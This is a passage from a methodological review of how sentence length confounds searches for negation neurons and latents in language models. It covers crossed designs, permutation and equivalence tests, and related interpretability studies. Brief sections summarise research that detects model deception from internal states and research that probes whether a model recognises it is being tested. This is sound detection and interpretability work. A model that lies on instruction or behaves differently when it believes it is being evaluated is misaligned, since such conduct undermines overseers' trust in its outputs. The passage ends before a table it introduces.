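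Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found this kind of interaction in small networks trained on artificial languages, where a word and its grammatical class each affected the next word. Even when the two effects were purely additive, the widest ReLU networks developed a small interaction, which differed reliably from zero in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. Networks without a nonlinear function can't develop such an interaction. In the last layers of six pretrained language models, the interaction between a word and its part of speech (as with "walk" as a noun or a verb) was larger than the effect of part of speech alone.

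The readout rule can also produce an interaction. If a neuron has the value 3 on "not" and 0 on every other token, its mean is 0.6 for the five-token negated sentence and 0.5 for the six-token one. The difference of −0.1 comes entirely from dividing by six instead of five.

An average over conditions can hide a strong interaction. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in true and false versions, both affirmative and negated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements separated true from false affirmative statements with an AUC of 0.981. For negated statements the AUC was 0.079, so the direction nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. The average of the two AUCs is 0.53, which looks like no effect. Length can't explain the reversal, because each AUC compares true and false statements of the same polarity.

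Truth and polarity also interact when people process sentences. According to *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*, true affirmative sentences are easier to process than false ones, but studies have found the true "Zebras are not dotted" harder than the false "Zebras are not stripy". A researcher who finds a sizeable interaction between length and negation should therefore report the effect of negation at each length as well as the average.

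### A set in which the affirmative sentences are longer

The uncontrolled comparison uses one diagonal of the 2×2 table. The other diagonal compares "It is not open." with "The door is now open.", where the affirmative sentence is longer. If the negated sentences have $\Delta L$ more tokens in the standard set and $\Delta L$ fewer in the reversed set, and there is no interaction, the expected differences are

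$$D_{\text{standard}} = \beta_P + \beta_L\,\Delta L, \qquad D_{\text{reversed}} = \beta_P - \beta_L\,\Delta L .$$

Half their sum is the effect of negation, and half their difference is the effect of length.

| Neuron | Standard set | Reversed set | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Negation only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

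The length neuron changes sign, but the negation neuron doesn't. The neuron that responds to both length and negation also changes sign, because length affects it more. A change of sign therefore shows that a neuron responds more strongly to length than to negation, but it doesn't rule out a response to negation.

A reversed set is easy to add to an existing unmatched one. The words that lengthen its affirmative sentences must also occur in negated sentences, or a neuron that responds to those words will look like a length neuron. The 2×2 table meets this condition because "It" and "The door" each occur in both affirmative and negated sentences.

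Length can reverse real results too. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) compared how well image captions and longer narratives predicted activity in regions of the visual brain. In a region that responds to places, narratives gave better predictions from language alone than one caption per image did, by 0.0110 and 0.0149 in the two participants. When four captions were used to match the narratives in length, the captions gave better predictions, by 0.0488 and 0.0378.

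### Rotating subjects and control words

A full experiment needs many sentence frames. A frame is a subject and a predicate, such as "The shop … open", from which the researcher makes all four sentences. In a large set, "It" is a poor choice of subject for the short versions, because every noun paired with "open" would give the same sentence, "It is not open.", and counting the duplicates would exaggerate the amount of data. Using "The shop" and "The old shop" instead avoids this and gives sentences of six and seven tokens in GPT-2.

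The control words should also be spread evenly over the frames. If "now" always occurred with "shop", a response to that combination could look like a response to polarity. A Latin square prevents this by placing each word exactly once in every row and every column:

| | open | clean | safe | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | now | still | also | indeed |
| The room | still | also | indeed | now |
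| The road | also | indeed | now | still |
| The park | indeed | now | still | also |

Each cell is a frame with four sentences. The top left cell contains "The shop is now open.", "The shop is not open.", "The old shop is now open." and "The old shop is not open." The square has 64 sentences in total. Using all four control words in every frame would take 160 sentences. That many is usually easy to run through a model, and the larger set would also show whether a control word acts differently with a particular subject. The square is more useful when people must check every sentence by hand.

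Reading studies use Latin squares because a person who has read one version of a sentence will read the next version differently. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) rotated its conditions across six lists, so that each participant saw one sentence from each of 60 sets. *EMTeC* (2024) did the same with 42 texts in 14 conditions. Prompts that contain several test sentences need similar counterbalancing. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) had models choose among ten therapeutic frameworks and used a Latin square to vary the order in which the prompt listed them. For negation neurons, giving the model one sentence at a time is simpler and also starts every sentence at the same position.

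### The Self-Contained Negation Test

Negation in one part of a text can be varied independently of negation in another. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) does this with two-sentence texts such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to …", in which a model fills in the final verb. The first sentence can be negated with "doesn't like to", and the second with "isn't happy to". Repeating "smoke" makes sense if both sentences are affirmative or both are negated, but is contradictory if only one is negated.

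For each model, they kept only texts in which it repeated the verb when both sentences were affirmative. The repetition rate for that version is therefore 100%, and any edit might lower it. As a control, they added "very" before "happy" instead of negating the sentence. The table shows how many percentage points the rate fell.

| Change to the text | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
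|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence negated | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| First sentence negated | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both negated | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" added to the second | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

RoBERTa uses GPT-2's vocabulary, in which "very" and the change from "is" to "isn't" each add one token, so this control also matches length for the RoBERTa models. In RoBERTa-large, negating the second sentence lowered repetition by 38.7 points more than adding "very". In BERT-large the difference was only 1.8 points, and Kletz and colleagues concluded that its results don't demonstrate an understanding of negation.

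Negating the first sentence adds two tokens in RoBERTa and has no control of the same length, but the crossed design provides another check. If the extra tokens caused the drop, it should be largest when both sentences are negated, which is the longest version. In RoBERTa-large, the drop was smaller in that version than with either negation alone. The interaction also cancels any effect that grows linearly with length, because the four versions have 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra tokens and $3 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 0$. BERT-large had the same pattern, although the comparison with "very" would not have suggested it. The pattern might reflect some sensitivity to negation, or only a tendency to repeat a verb when the two sentences have the same form.

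Kletz and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier test by Gubelmann and Handschuh and found that other words strongly changed the results. In RoBERTa-large, repetition was between 6.7 and 68.8 points lower after a negative first sentence than after an affirmative one, depending on whether the second sentence contained "does" or "really". (The first sentences in that test differed in more than polarity.)

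*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with models that generate text. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini received an assumption and a claim about the same event, each affirmative or negated with "did not". Both models tended to answer "true" when the polarities agreed and "false" when they differed. If affirmative is +1 and negated is −1, the correct answer depends on the product of the two polarities, which is a pure interaction. A neuron that tracked this product would have the same average activation for affirmative and negated claims, so a search that averaged over assumptions would miss it.

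### Analysing a crossed set

For each neuron, the researcher can fit

$$y = \mu + u_f + \beta_P P + \beta_L L + \beta_{PL} P L + \varepsilon ,$$

where $u_f$ is the typical level of frame $f$, $P$ is ½ for negated sentences and −½ for affirmative ones, and $L$ is ½ for long sentences and −½ for short ones. Every frame contains both polarities at both lengths, so polarity and length are no longer collinear within it. For the neuron in the first 2×2 table, $\beta_P$ is 0.1, $\beta_L$ is 0.2 and $\beta_{PL}$ is 0.

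The coding of the conditions matters when negation and length interact. Many programs code the conditions as 0 and 1, which makes $\beta_P$ the effect of negation in short sentences only. For the ReLU neuron above, that effect would be 0, while coding with ½ and −½ gives the average effect of 0.1.

A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the noise. The researcher randomly swaps the labels "affirmative" and "negated" within each frame and length, recalculates the score and repeats this $B$ times. Vicidomini, who swapped true and false labels within pairs and reran the whole analysis each time, calculated the p-value as

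$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{real score}\}}{B+1} .$$

If the control word has a larger effect in some frames than in others, the two pairs in a frame aren't independent, so it is safer to swap both or neither.

Shuffling labels across all the sentences would be much less sensitive than swapping them within each frame and length. Suppose activations also vary between frames with a standard deviation of 0.3. In 40 frames, a polarity effect of 0.1 is 6.3 standard errors from zero with the restricted swaps, but only about 1.9 with the full shuffle. Kim and Kim (2026), in *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?*, proved that shuffling within groups is more powerful when the groups differ. A full shuffle loses power as the differences between groups grow, but shuffling within groups does not.

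Sentences selected from a corpus have no frames, so the researcher swaps labels among sentences with the same token count. Including neighbouring lengths when there are few such sentences reintroduces the length effect. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) also shows that naively restricting swaps to nearby positions can produce far too many false positives, even when a full shuffle would be valid.

The average difference will miss a neuron whose activation rises under negation in short sentences and falls in long ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) describes a score that can detect such a neuron, the sum of the absolute differences in each group. To test the interaction between length and negation, the researcher can randomly swap the long and short differences within each frame.

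Computing a separate p-value for each neuron requires many shuffles when there are thousands of neurons. In GPT-2 Small, which has 36,864, a neuron could pass the Bonferroni threshold only with at least 737,279 shuffles. A max-T test needs far fewer. In each shuffle, the researcher applies the same swaps to every neuron and records only the largest score. A neuron passes if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima.

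### Testing the selected neurons on new frames

Using the same sentences to choose neurons and to measure their response is called double dipping, and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it back to the 1940s. The top neuron in a long list scores high partly by luck. With 20 frames and noise of 0.1, the standard error of the polarity effect is 0.022. If none of the 36,864 neurons responded to negation, the largest apparent effect would still be about 0.10, as large as the real effect in the 2×2 example. The neuron that showed it would have an expected effect of zero on new frames.

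The usual solution is to select neurons on half the frames and test them on the other half. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this in a search for neurons that respond to truth. *CogEEGAgent* (2026) measured the benefit in simulated analyses of brain recordings with 9 or 12 candidate measurements. Reporting the best one without correction gave 16.5% false positives, while testing it on new data gave 4.9%. A max-T test had more power, and the paper recommends it when the researcher can rerun the entire search. Rerunning the search is easy with stored activations, but testing on new frames also shows whether the response extends to other sentences.

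All four sentences of a frame must go into the same half. Doan and colleagues divided 1,000 events into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, and kept all prompts about an event in the same set. They also did not use held-out events as distractors in the training prompts.

Holding out whole subjects or predicates is better still. When Yoon and colleagues selected the 256 most important neurons for questions about a single relation, on average only 21.5% were among the top 256 for all questions. Part of this difference is noise, because some relations had as few as eight training pairs, but neurons selected on one kind of sentence may not generalise to others. In the Latin square above, a researcher could select neurons using "shop" and "room" and test them on "road" and "park". Both halves would then contain every predicate and control word.

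Researchers can also select neurons separately in each half of the data and compare the lists. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this for 67 grammatical phenomena, taking the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The lists from the two halves overlapped by 63 to 95%, compared with about 1% when the labels were arbitrary. But if negated and affirmative sentences differ in length, a list of length neurons could be just as stable. To check for length specifically, a researcher with a crossed set can rank neurons by how differently they respond to long and short affirmative sentences, then count how many of the top-ranked neurons also appear in the negation list.

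### Reporting a null result

Suppose a candidate neuron's activation differed by 0.2 in the original unmatched pairs, but its polarity effect in a crossed set of 40 frames is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.016. The 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, so negation probably accounts for no more than about a fifth of the original difference. Reporting the interval is more informative than reporting only that the effect is "not significant", since a set too small to detect any effect would give that result too.

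An equivalence test turns this into a formal conclusion. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a procedure with two one-sided tests, which begins by setting the smallest effect that would matter. If the researcher sets this at 0.05, one test asks whether the data rule out an effect of 0.05 or more, and the other whether they rule out −0.05 or less:

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.01}{0.016} \approx 2.5, \qquad \frac{0.01 + 0.05}{0.016} \approx 3.8 .$$

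Both ratios exceed the critical value of 1.69, so the researcher can conclude that any response to negation is smaller than 0.05 in either direction. With only ten frames and the same estimate, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.08, and the smaller ratio would be 1.3, below the critical value of 1.83. That result would show neither a response to negation nor the absence of one.

No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, so the choice of bound matters. In its example from pain research, the bound is 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. Neurons have no such threshold, so the researcher could use a fixed share of the original difference, such as the quarter used here. The researcher should choose that share before running the crossed set.

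Interactions need the same care because they are harder to measure. In the 40-frame example, the interaction has a standard error of 0.032, twice that of the polarity effect. Even if the estimate were zero, the 95% interval would run from -0.064 to 0.064. A neuron with an average polarity effect of 0.1 could still have an effect of 0.07 in short sentences and 0.13 in long ones. Halving the standard error would take four times as many frames.

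## Results of studies that controlled for length

No published study appears to have run a length-matched or crossed experiment on negation neurons. Nobody seems to have selected neurons using negated sentences that were longer than the affirmative ones, then reported how many still respond to negation when the lengths are equal, so it is unknown how many proposed negation neurons are selective because of length.

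A few studies of negation come close to comparing results before and after controlling for length, and researchers working on other questions have made that comparison. In one case the result reversed, and in another the difference shrank but did not disappear.

### Studies of negation

Yoon and colleagues' work is the closest in subject. They selected 256 neurons by their activations at the last token of each prompt, which is at least one position later in the negated prompt. To compare the other words, they skipped the inserted negation and aligned the rest, so "capital" in one question is matched with "capital" in the other even though it appears later in the negated version.

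At the last token, negation changed the model's internal state in a similar direction in most examples. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, where 1 would mean identical directions. A negation signal would produce such a shared change, but so could one extra token. Yoon and colleagues also found that the selected neurons matter more for the answer than random ones from the same layers, but this comparison doesn't show whether the selected neurons respond to length.

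A neutral control would be easy to add, since "What is now the capital of Spain?" has the same number of words as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In the existing prompts, "not" adds one word and "by no means" adds three, so they also allow the regression on added length described earlier.

To find sparse-autoencoder latents that respond to negation, Nguyen and colleagues ranked latents by their mean difference in activation between negated and affirmative sentences at the first token of the verb. In "We will not finish the chapter tonight", the verb comes one position later than in the affirmative version. In each of three models, a single latent was enough to add or remove negation in translations, which would be surprising if it tracked only length. Some of their Chinese pairs may have equal token counts, because the negation word can merge with the next word. Comparing the latents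 on those pairs and the rest would test for a length effect without new sentences.

Zhou and colleagues' prompts may already be well matched, if the others resemble their printed example with "indeed". But matched prompts alone can't show how much the matching changed the results. In the Self-Contained Negation Test, Kletz and colleagues compared inserting a negation with inserting "very" as a control, but they measured a model's answers, not its neurons.

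### Controlling for distance

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) also studied how a model represents negation internally, this time controlling for distance from "not". In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, they trained classifiers to tell from the representation of a single token whether the sentence contained "not" elsewhere. They used 40,000 sentences with "not" and 40,000 without, and did not test the negation itself or any auxiliary verb that can carry it. Accuracy was between 72 and 77% for four BERT and RoBERTa models, compared with 50% for guessing.

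The researchers then asked whether the representation depends on the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence it reverses. In "I don't know anyone here, I must leave", "anyone" is inside the scope and "leave" is outside. Words inside the scope are usually closer to "not", and accuracy fell with distance from "not", so the researchers compared words at the same distance. At almost every distance, accuracy was slightly higher inside the scope.

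This small difference remained after the control for distance, but it was not specific to negation. When the researchers tried to detect words other than "not", a token from the same clause as the word also gave better results than one from outside it. The models may simply represent which words share a clause.

The study controlled for distance but not for sentence length. A longer sentence is more likely to contain any given word, so randomly drawn sentences with "not" are probably longer on average than those without. Length could therefore account for part of the overall accuracy. Length matters less for the comparison between words inside and outside the scope, because all of those test sentences contain "not".

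Inserted words can also affect measurements unrelated to negation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested probes that reconstruct the grammatical links between words. They put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which increases the distance but leaves the link unchanged. When the verb was three words after the subject, accuracy on that link had already fallen by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verb is also three words after the subject in "The door does not open", so such a probe might do worse on this sentence than on "The door opens" even if negation had no effect on how the model represents syntax.

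### Random tokens of the same length

In *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022) looked for similarities between two groups of sentences, whereas most neuron studies look for differences. They paired 1,169 active sentences with passive versions, such as "She took the book" and "The book was taken by her", and ran both through an English-German translation model. The passive sentences had 2.0 more tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

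In this study, a neuron is one of the 1,024 coordinates of a layer's output, averaged over the words of a sentence. Each neuron has one list of values for the active sentences and another for the passive ones. If the two lists correlate strongly, the neuron might represent something that both versions of a sentence share, such as their meaning.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each sentence with the same number of random tokens. These sequences shared no meaning with the originals, yet their activations reproduced much of the correlation.

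The cause was the model's position encoding, which adds sines and cosines of each token's position to its vector. For a sine with frequency $\omega$, the average over a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sin(\omega p) = \frac{\sin(n\omega/2)\,\sin((n+1)\omega/2)}{n\,\sin(\omega/2)} ,$$

which depends only on $n$. If $\omega$ is small, this is close to $\omega(n+1)/2$ and grows steadily with length. Long active sentences have long passive partners, so their averages rise and fall together. Each layer adds its output to what it received, so the position signal also reaches later layers. When the researchers measured activations inside a layer, before this addition, the effect disappeared.

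The reverse test, which removed the position encoding but kept the words, reproduced another part of the correlation, because an active sentence and its passive version share most of their words. With the position encoding removed and the words replaced, correlations were between −0.27 and 0.31. Pairs of unrelated active sentences also correlated only weakly, between −0.17 and 0.20, so sharing the active voice was not enough to produce a strong correlation.

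In this study, similar lengths created a false similarity, whereas in a search for negation neurons, a difference in length creates a false difference. One neuron can show both effects. Suppose its activation is 0.1 times the token's position, the active sentences have 5 to 12 tokens, and each passive version has two more. The neuron's averages run from 0.30 to 0.65 for the active sentences and are exactly 0.10 higher for their passive versions. The active and passive averages have a correlation of 1, which wrongly suggests that the change of voice doesn't affect the neuron. A paired comparison would find the same difference in every pair, wrongly suggesting that the neuron responds to the passive.

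A researcher could use random tokens to quickly check whether a neuron in a negation experiment responds to length. For the door pair, they would generate many random sequences of five and six tokens, all ending in a full stop, and compare the neuron's average values at the two lengths. The length neuron from the earlier 40-pair example would show its usual difference of 0.2, and the negation neuron would show none. Random content makes individual values noisier, but it is easy to generate enough sequences to average out the noise. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.3, 1,000 sequences at each length give a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference.

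However, the random-token check can miss a length effect. A neuron may stay at zero on all random text but respond to position in ordinary sentences, as the ReLU example with an interaction suggests. Affirmative sentences of two lengths are a better control, but random tokens are useful when a researcher has no time to write those sentences.

Patel and colleagues concluded that no specific set of neurons distinguished active from passive sentences. They could still push translations towards the active voice by shifting many neurons at once, so the model represents the distinction, probably across many neurons. Negation may be represented similarly, so a search that controls for length might find few selective neurons even in a model that handles negation well.

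### A contrast that changed sign

In the brain-imaging study *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, matching the texts for length reversed the language-only comparison described earlier. It also reversed the study's main comparison for the same brain regions, which concerns how much vision adds to a text. Two people each viewed 10,000 photographs while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers then predicted this activity from two sources, visual features of each photograph and an embedding of a text describing it. They defined the contribution of vision as

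$$\Delta_V(L) = r(V+L) - r(L) ,$$

where $r(V+L)$ is the accuracy of predictions from vision and language together and $r(L)$ is the accuracy from language alone. A large value means that the text leaves out much of the information that helps predict the brain's response.

The study compared short captions with longer spoken narratives by subtracting vision's contribution for narratives from its contribution for captions. A positive difference means the narrative is the better substitute for the picture. Captions averaged 10.4 words and narratives 41.3, so the researchers also compared texts of similar length. The table gives the results for brain regions that respond to places.

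| Texts compared | Length in words | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caption, full narrative | 10 and 41 | +0.012 | +0.015 |
| Four captions, full narrative | 42 and 41 | −0.031 | −0.023 |
| One caption, start of narrative | 10 and 10 | −0.121 | −0.116 |
| One caption, middle of narrative | 10 and 10 | −0.141 | −0.135 |

The original comparison favoured narratives, but every comparison at similar length favoured captions. Comparing four captions with a narrative, instead of one, moved the result in the same direction in all six regions tested, by 0.030 to 0.050. After that, the result was negative in every region for both participants. (On the 1,000 photographs that both had seen, the result for places was less consistent.)

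The size of the effect depended on how the researchers matched the lengths. Shortening the narrative gave a difference about four to six times as large as adding captions did. The choice of which ten words to keep changed the result by about 0.02, more than the original difference. Using four captions also changes more than length, because they come from four people and repeat one another. Adding a control word such as "now" or "indeed" to match sentence lengths has a similar drawback.

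To test whether the meaning of the texts mattered, the researchers replaced the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with random ones of the same type, keeping the length and grammatical words unchanged. Captions still predicted activity better in regions that respond to faces and bodies, and the result for places turned positive again. The number of words like "the" and "a" in a text alone predicted some of the activity in the place regions, with a correlation of about 0.15. Texts of equal length can therefore still differ in surface features that improve the predictions.

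For negation, the study is mainly a warning about comparisons, because length probably affected its results in a different way. A narrative has about 30 more words than a caption and so describes more of the picture. Averaging the embeddings of several ten-word extracts from a narrative recovered about three quarters of the gap between one extract and the full text. Because each input had at most ten words, the position of words in a long text can't explain that part. Adding "not" to a sentence adds only one token, and the likely problems in that case are position and the readout rule.

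### Padding the shorter prompts

A difference can also shrink under length control without disappearing. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) looked for a sign of deception in the internal states of language models. In the deceptive prompts, a role-play instruction told the model to give a false answer to a question it could answer correctly. The honest prompts asked the same question without that instruction, so they were shorter.

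The measure, called residual rank, treats the model's internal states as a table with one row per token. The table's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ show how strongly the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions, and residual rank is the share that lies outside the eight strongest:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i} .$$

This measure depends on length by construction. A prompt with $n$ tokens has at most $n$ singular values above zero, so for $n \ge 8$ its residual rank can't exceed $1 - 8/n$. The limit is 0 for 8 tokens, 0.5 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

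Nyoma tested the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 20 geography facts, and controlled for length by adding repeated "Note:" tokens before each shorter prompt until the token counts were equal. The average for honest prompts rose from 0.160 to 0.179, while the average for lies was 0.238. The ratio between the conditions fell from 1.49 to 1.33, and the difference shrank by about a quarter. Every lie still scored higher than every honest answer, giving an AUC of 1.

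Twenty facts are a small sample. Even if the lie scores higher in all 20 pairs, the 95% interval for how often this would happen with new facts extends down to about 83%. The reported p-value of about $10^{-6}$ adds little, because it is roughly the smallest value a one-sided Wilcoxon test can give with 20 pairs.

The repeated filler is a larger concern, because it may add less to residual rank than ordinary text would. In an extreme example, 20 tokens whose vectors have equal length and are all perpendicular give a residual rank of 0.60. Adding 20 more tokens in new directions raises it to 0.80. But if the 20 added tokens all share one new direction, they contribute a single large singular value, and residual rank falls to 0.53. Real "Note:" tokens are not identical inside the model, and the measured value did rise slightly. Still, varied text of the same length might have raised it further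 and reduced the difference more.

A stronger control would use honest prompts with equally long, natural instructions. Another experiment in the paper comes close to this. The model played a game in which it had to invent a lie to mislead an opponent, and in the control version it helped a teammate. Nyoma reports that the two prompts were nearly equal in length. Every lie again had a higher residual rank than the matching truthful answer, for 24 facts in one model and 11 in another. An instruction to hide the lie raised the residual rank further, but that prompt was longer, so Nyoma does not attribute the whole increase to concealment.

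The equivalent result for a negation neuron would be a smaller but clear response after sentences are matched for length, as with the neuron that responds to both length and negation in the crossed design. The comparison is limited because residual rank summarises a whole table of activations and depends on length more directly than a single neuron does. Padding causes the same problem for neurons, because a neuron can respond to the filler itself, such as the placeholder "###".

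### Equal length, different format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* shows that matching length does not guarantee that a probe learns the intended property. Earlier studies trained probes to tell whether a model was processing a test question or a real user's request. Test questions often have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, so a probe could succeed by recognising the format.

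They are also longer. The benchmark questions in this study had a median of 248 characters, against 113 for the user requests. The study removed this difference by histogram matching. It divided the lengths of the benchmark questions into 30 bins, each holding a similar number of questions, and drew as many user requests from each bin as it contained benchmark questions. This left 1,076 prompts in each group with similar length distributions. (With about 36 prompts per bin, some differences within bins remain, and equal numbers of characters do not guarantee equal numbers of tokens.)

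The study trained a probe on these two groups, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. It then tested the probe on two more groups, user requests rewritten in benchmark format and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. The study also trained a second probe on all four groups.

| Prompts | Source | Called a test by the first probe | Called a test by the second probe |
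|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | User | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | User | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned to recognise the format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect. Answers that the rewriting model had mistakenly added to some requests initially hid part of the problem. Before the researcher removed them, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

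The second probe's results look much better, but length may have helped it. The study matched lengths only for the original two groups, not for the new conditions. The dialogue openings were shorter than the user requests, and the rewritten requests were slightly longer than the benchmark questions, so the test prompts were shorter in both formats.

In a negation experiment with sentences matched for length, the word "not" is still a confound, like the benchmark format. It appears in every negated sentence and in no affirmative one, so a neuron that responds to the word itself would separate the two groups perfectly. Matching for length rules out sentence length as the explanation for a neuron's response, but the neuron may still be detecting the word rather than the reversal of meaning.

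### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Token injection tests whether a few words are enough to activate a unit. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used it on sparse-autoencoder latents that seemed to respond to reasoning. They compared ordinary web text with worked solutions to problems, cutting the inputs to 64 tokens so that longer texts had no advantage. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took each latent's maximum activation over the tokens, ranked the latents by the standardised difference between the two groups and kept the top 100.

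For each of these latents, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts and put a few of them into web text. Some versions added three tokens at the start or spread them through the text, and others replaced existing words. They also inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. A latent that tracks reasoning shouldn't respond much to these changes, because adding a few words like "wait" or "therefore" to web text doesn't make it reasoning.

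Many of the latents responded. The table shows four of the combinations, all with mathematics solutions as the reasoning text, and sorts the 100 latents by the size of the strongest effect.

| Model and layer | Large (0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
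| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Across all combinations, between 45 and 90% of the latents showed at least a small effect. The small effects are weaker evidence because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result for each latent. In the 14 main combinations, between 29 and 75% of the latents still showed a medium or large effect.

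The inserted tokens also make some texts longer, but this can hardly explain the results. If activations were independent draws from a normal distribution, lengthening a text from 64 to 67 tokens would raise the standardised difference in maximum activation by only about 0.04, well below the 0.2 needed for a small effect.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. A language model proposed what each latent might be detecting and wrote counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that should activate the latent or paraphrases of reasoning that should not. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down". The test is demanding, and without a known reasoning latent to try it on, it is hard to say whether any latent could pass.

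The paper also offers a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Their training penalises activity, which in a simplified model reduces every component by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.3, a cue with strength 1 in a single direction keeps a strength of 0.7. If a more varied pattern of the same total strength is spread over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, and nearly all of them are set to zero. By the paper's formula, less than 0.3% of the pattern's squared strength survives. "Not" is a frequent and stable cue, so a latent found by contrasting negated and affirmative sentences may represent the word better than it represents the word's effect on the sentence. This argument does not apply directly to feed-forward neurons.

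Token injection needs a change before it can test a negation neuron, because inserting "not" into an affirmative sentence usually negates it, and a genuine negation neuron should respond. It is more useful to insert the other tokens that activate the neuron in negated sentences. Words such as "any" and "yet" often accompany negation, so a neuron that responds to them would look selective for negation in natural text even if sentence lengths were equal. Suppose the token that most strongly activates a candidate neuron is "yet", as in "The door is not open yet." The researcher can compare "The door may open yet." with "The door may open now.", which have six tokens each in GPT-2 and contain no negation. If the neuron activates as strongly on the first of these as on the negated sentence, and much less on the second, it is probably responding to "yet".

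## Testing whether a neuron responds to negation once length is matched

Suppose a neuron has passed all the earlier checks. Its value is higher for "The door is not open." than for "The door is now open.", and the difference holds with other control words, at several lengths and in new frames. Length can't explain this difference, but at least four other things can, because each may change when "not" replaces the control word.

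| Explanation | What the neuron responds to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cue detector | The token "not" | Other forms of negation, and "not" in sentences that it does not negate |
| Frequency or surprise | How common or unexpected a word is | Control words that are more expected than "not" and ones that are less expected |
| Truth value | Whether the sentence is true | True and false sentences in both polarities |
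| Next-word prediction | The word the model is about to produce | Affirmative prompts with the same answer |

These tests need only the activations from ordinary runs. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, the researcher has to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

### Cue detectors and negation neurons

A neuron that responds only to the token "not" should not respond to other negation cues. The researcher can repeat the comparison with "The door is never open." and "The door is always open.", or with "The door cannot open." and "The door can open." The two sentences in each pair have the same number of tokens in GPT-2, and none contains the token "not".

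Models contain units that respond to the negation cue itself. Of the three polarity-changing latents Nguyen and colleagues studied, the one in Gemma-3-4B activates on negation markers across languages, the one in Llama-3.1-8B on words in negated contexts, and the one in Qwen3.5-9B on both. The Gemma latent responds to more than the English word "not", but a learned list of negation words could explain its behavior.

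In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues used sentences with invented words, which have no associations from training. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B they found latents that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and they argue that these latents represent negation in general. The latents are unlikely to be detecting a single word, since they respond to a range of cues. But a latent that responds to a family of negative words would give the same result, so a stricter test needs sentences in which the same words sometimes negate the statement and sometimes don't.

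These two sentences consist of the same eight GPT-2 tokens in a different order:

- The door was open not long ago.
- The door was not open long ago.

Only the second sentence denies that the door was open, since "not" applies to "long" in the first. A neuron that is active only on "not" has the same mean and maximum activation in both sentences.

"Not only" works in a similar way. "The shop is not only open but busy." means that the shop is open, while "The shop is not fully open but busy." means that it is not fully open. Both sentences have nine tokens, with "not" in fourth place. In a model like GPT-2, the activations at "not" are identical in the two sentences because the words up to that point are the same, so the test has to read activations at a later token.

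Double negation distinguishes neurons that respond to negation words from neurons that respond to whether the sentence as a whole is negative. The four sentences below have six tokens each, and the numbers are the activations of three invented neurons.

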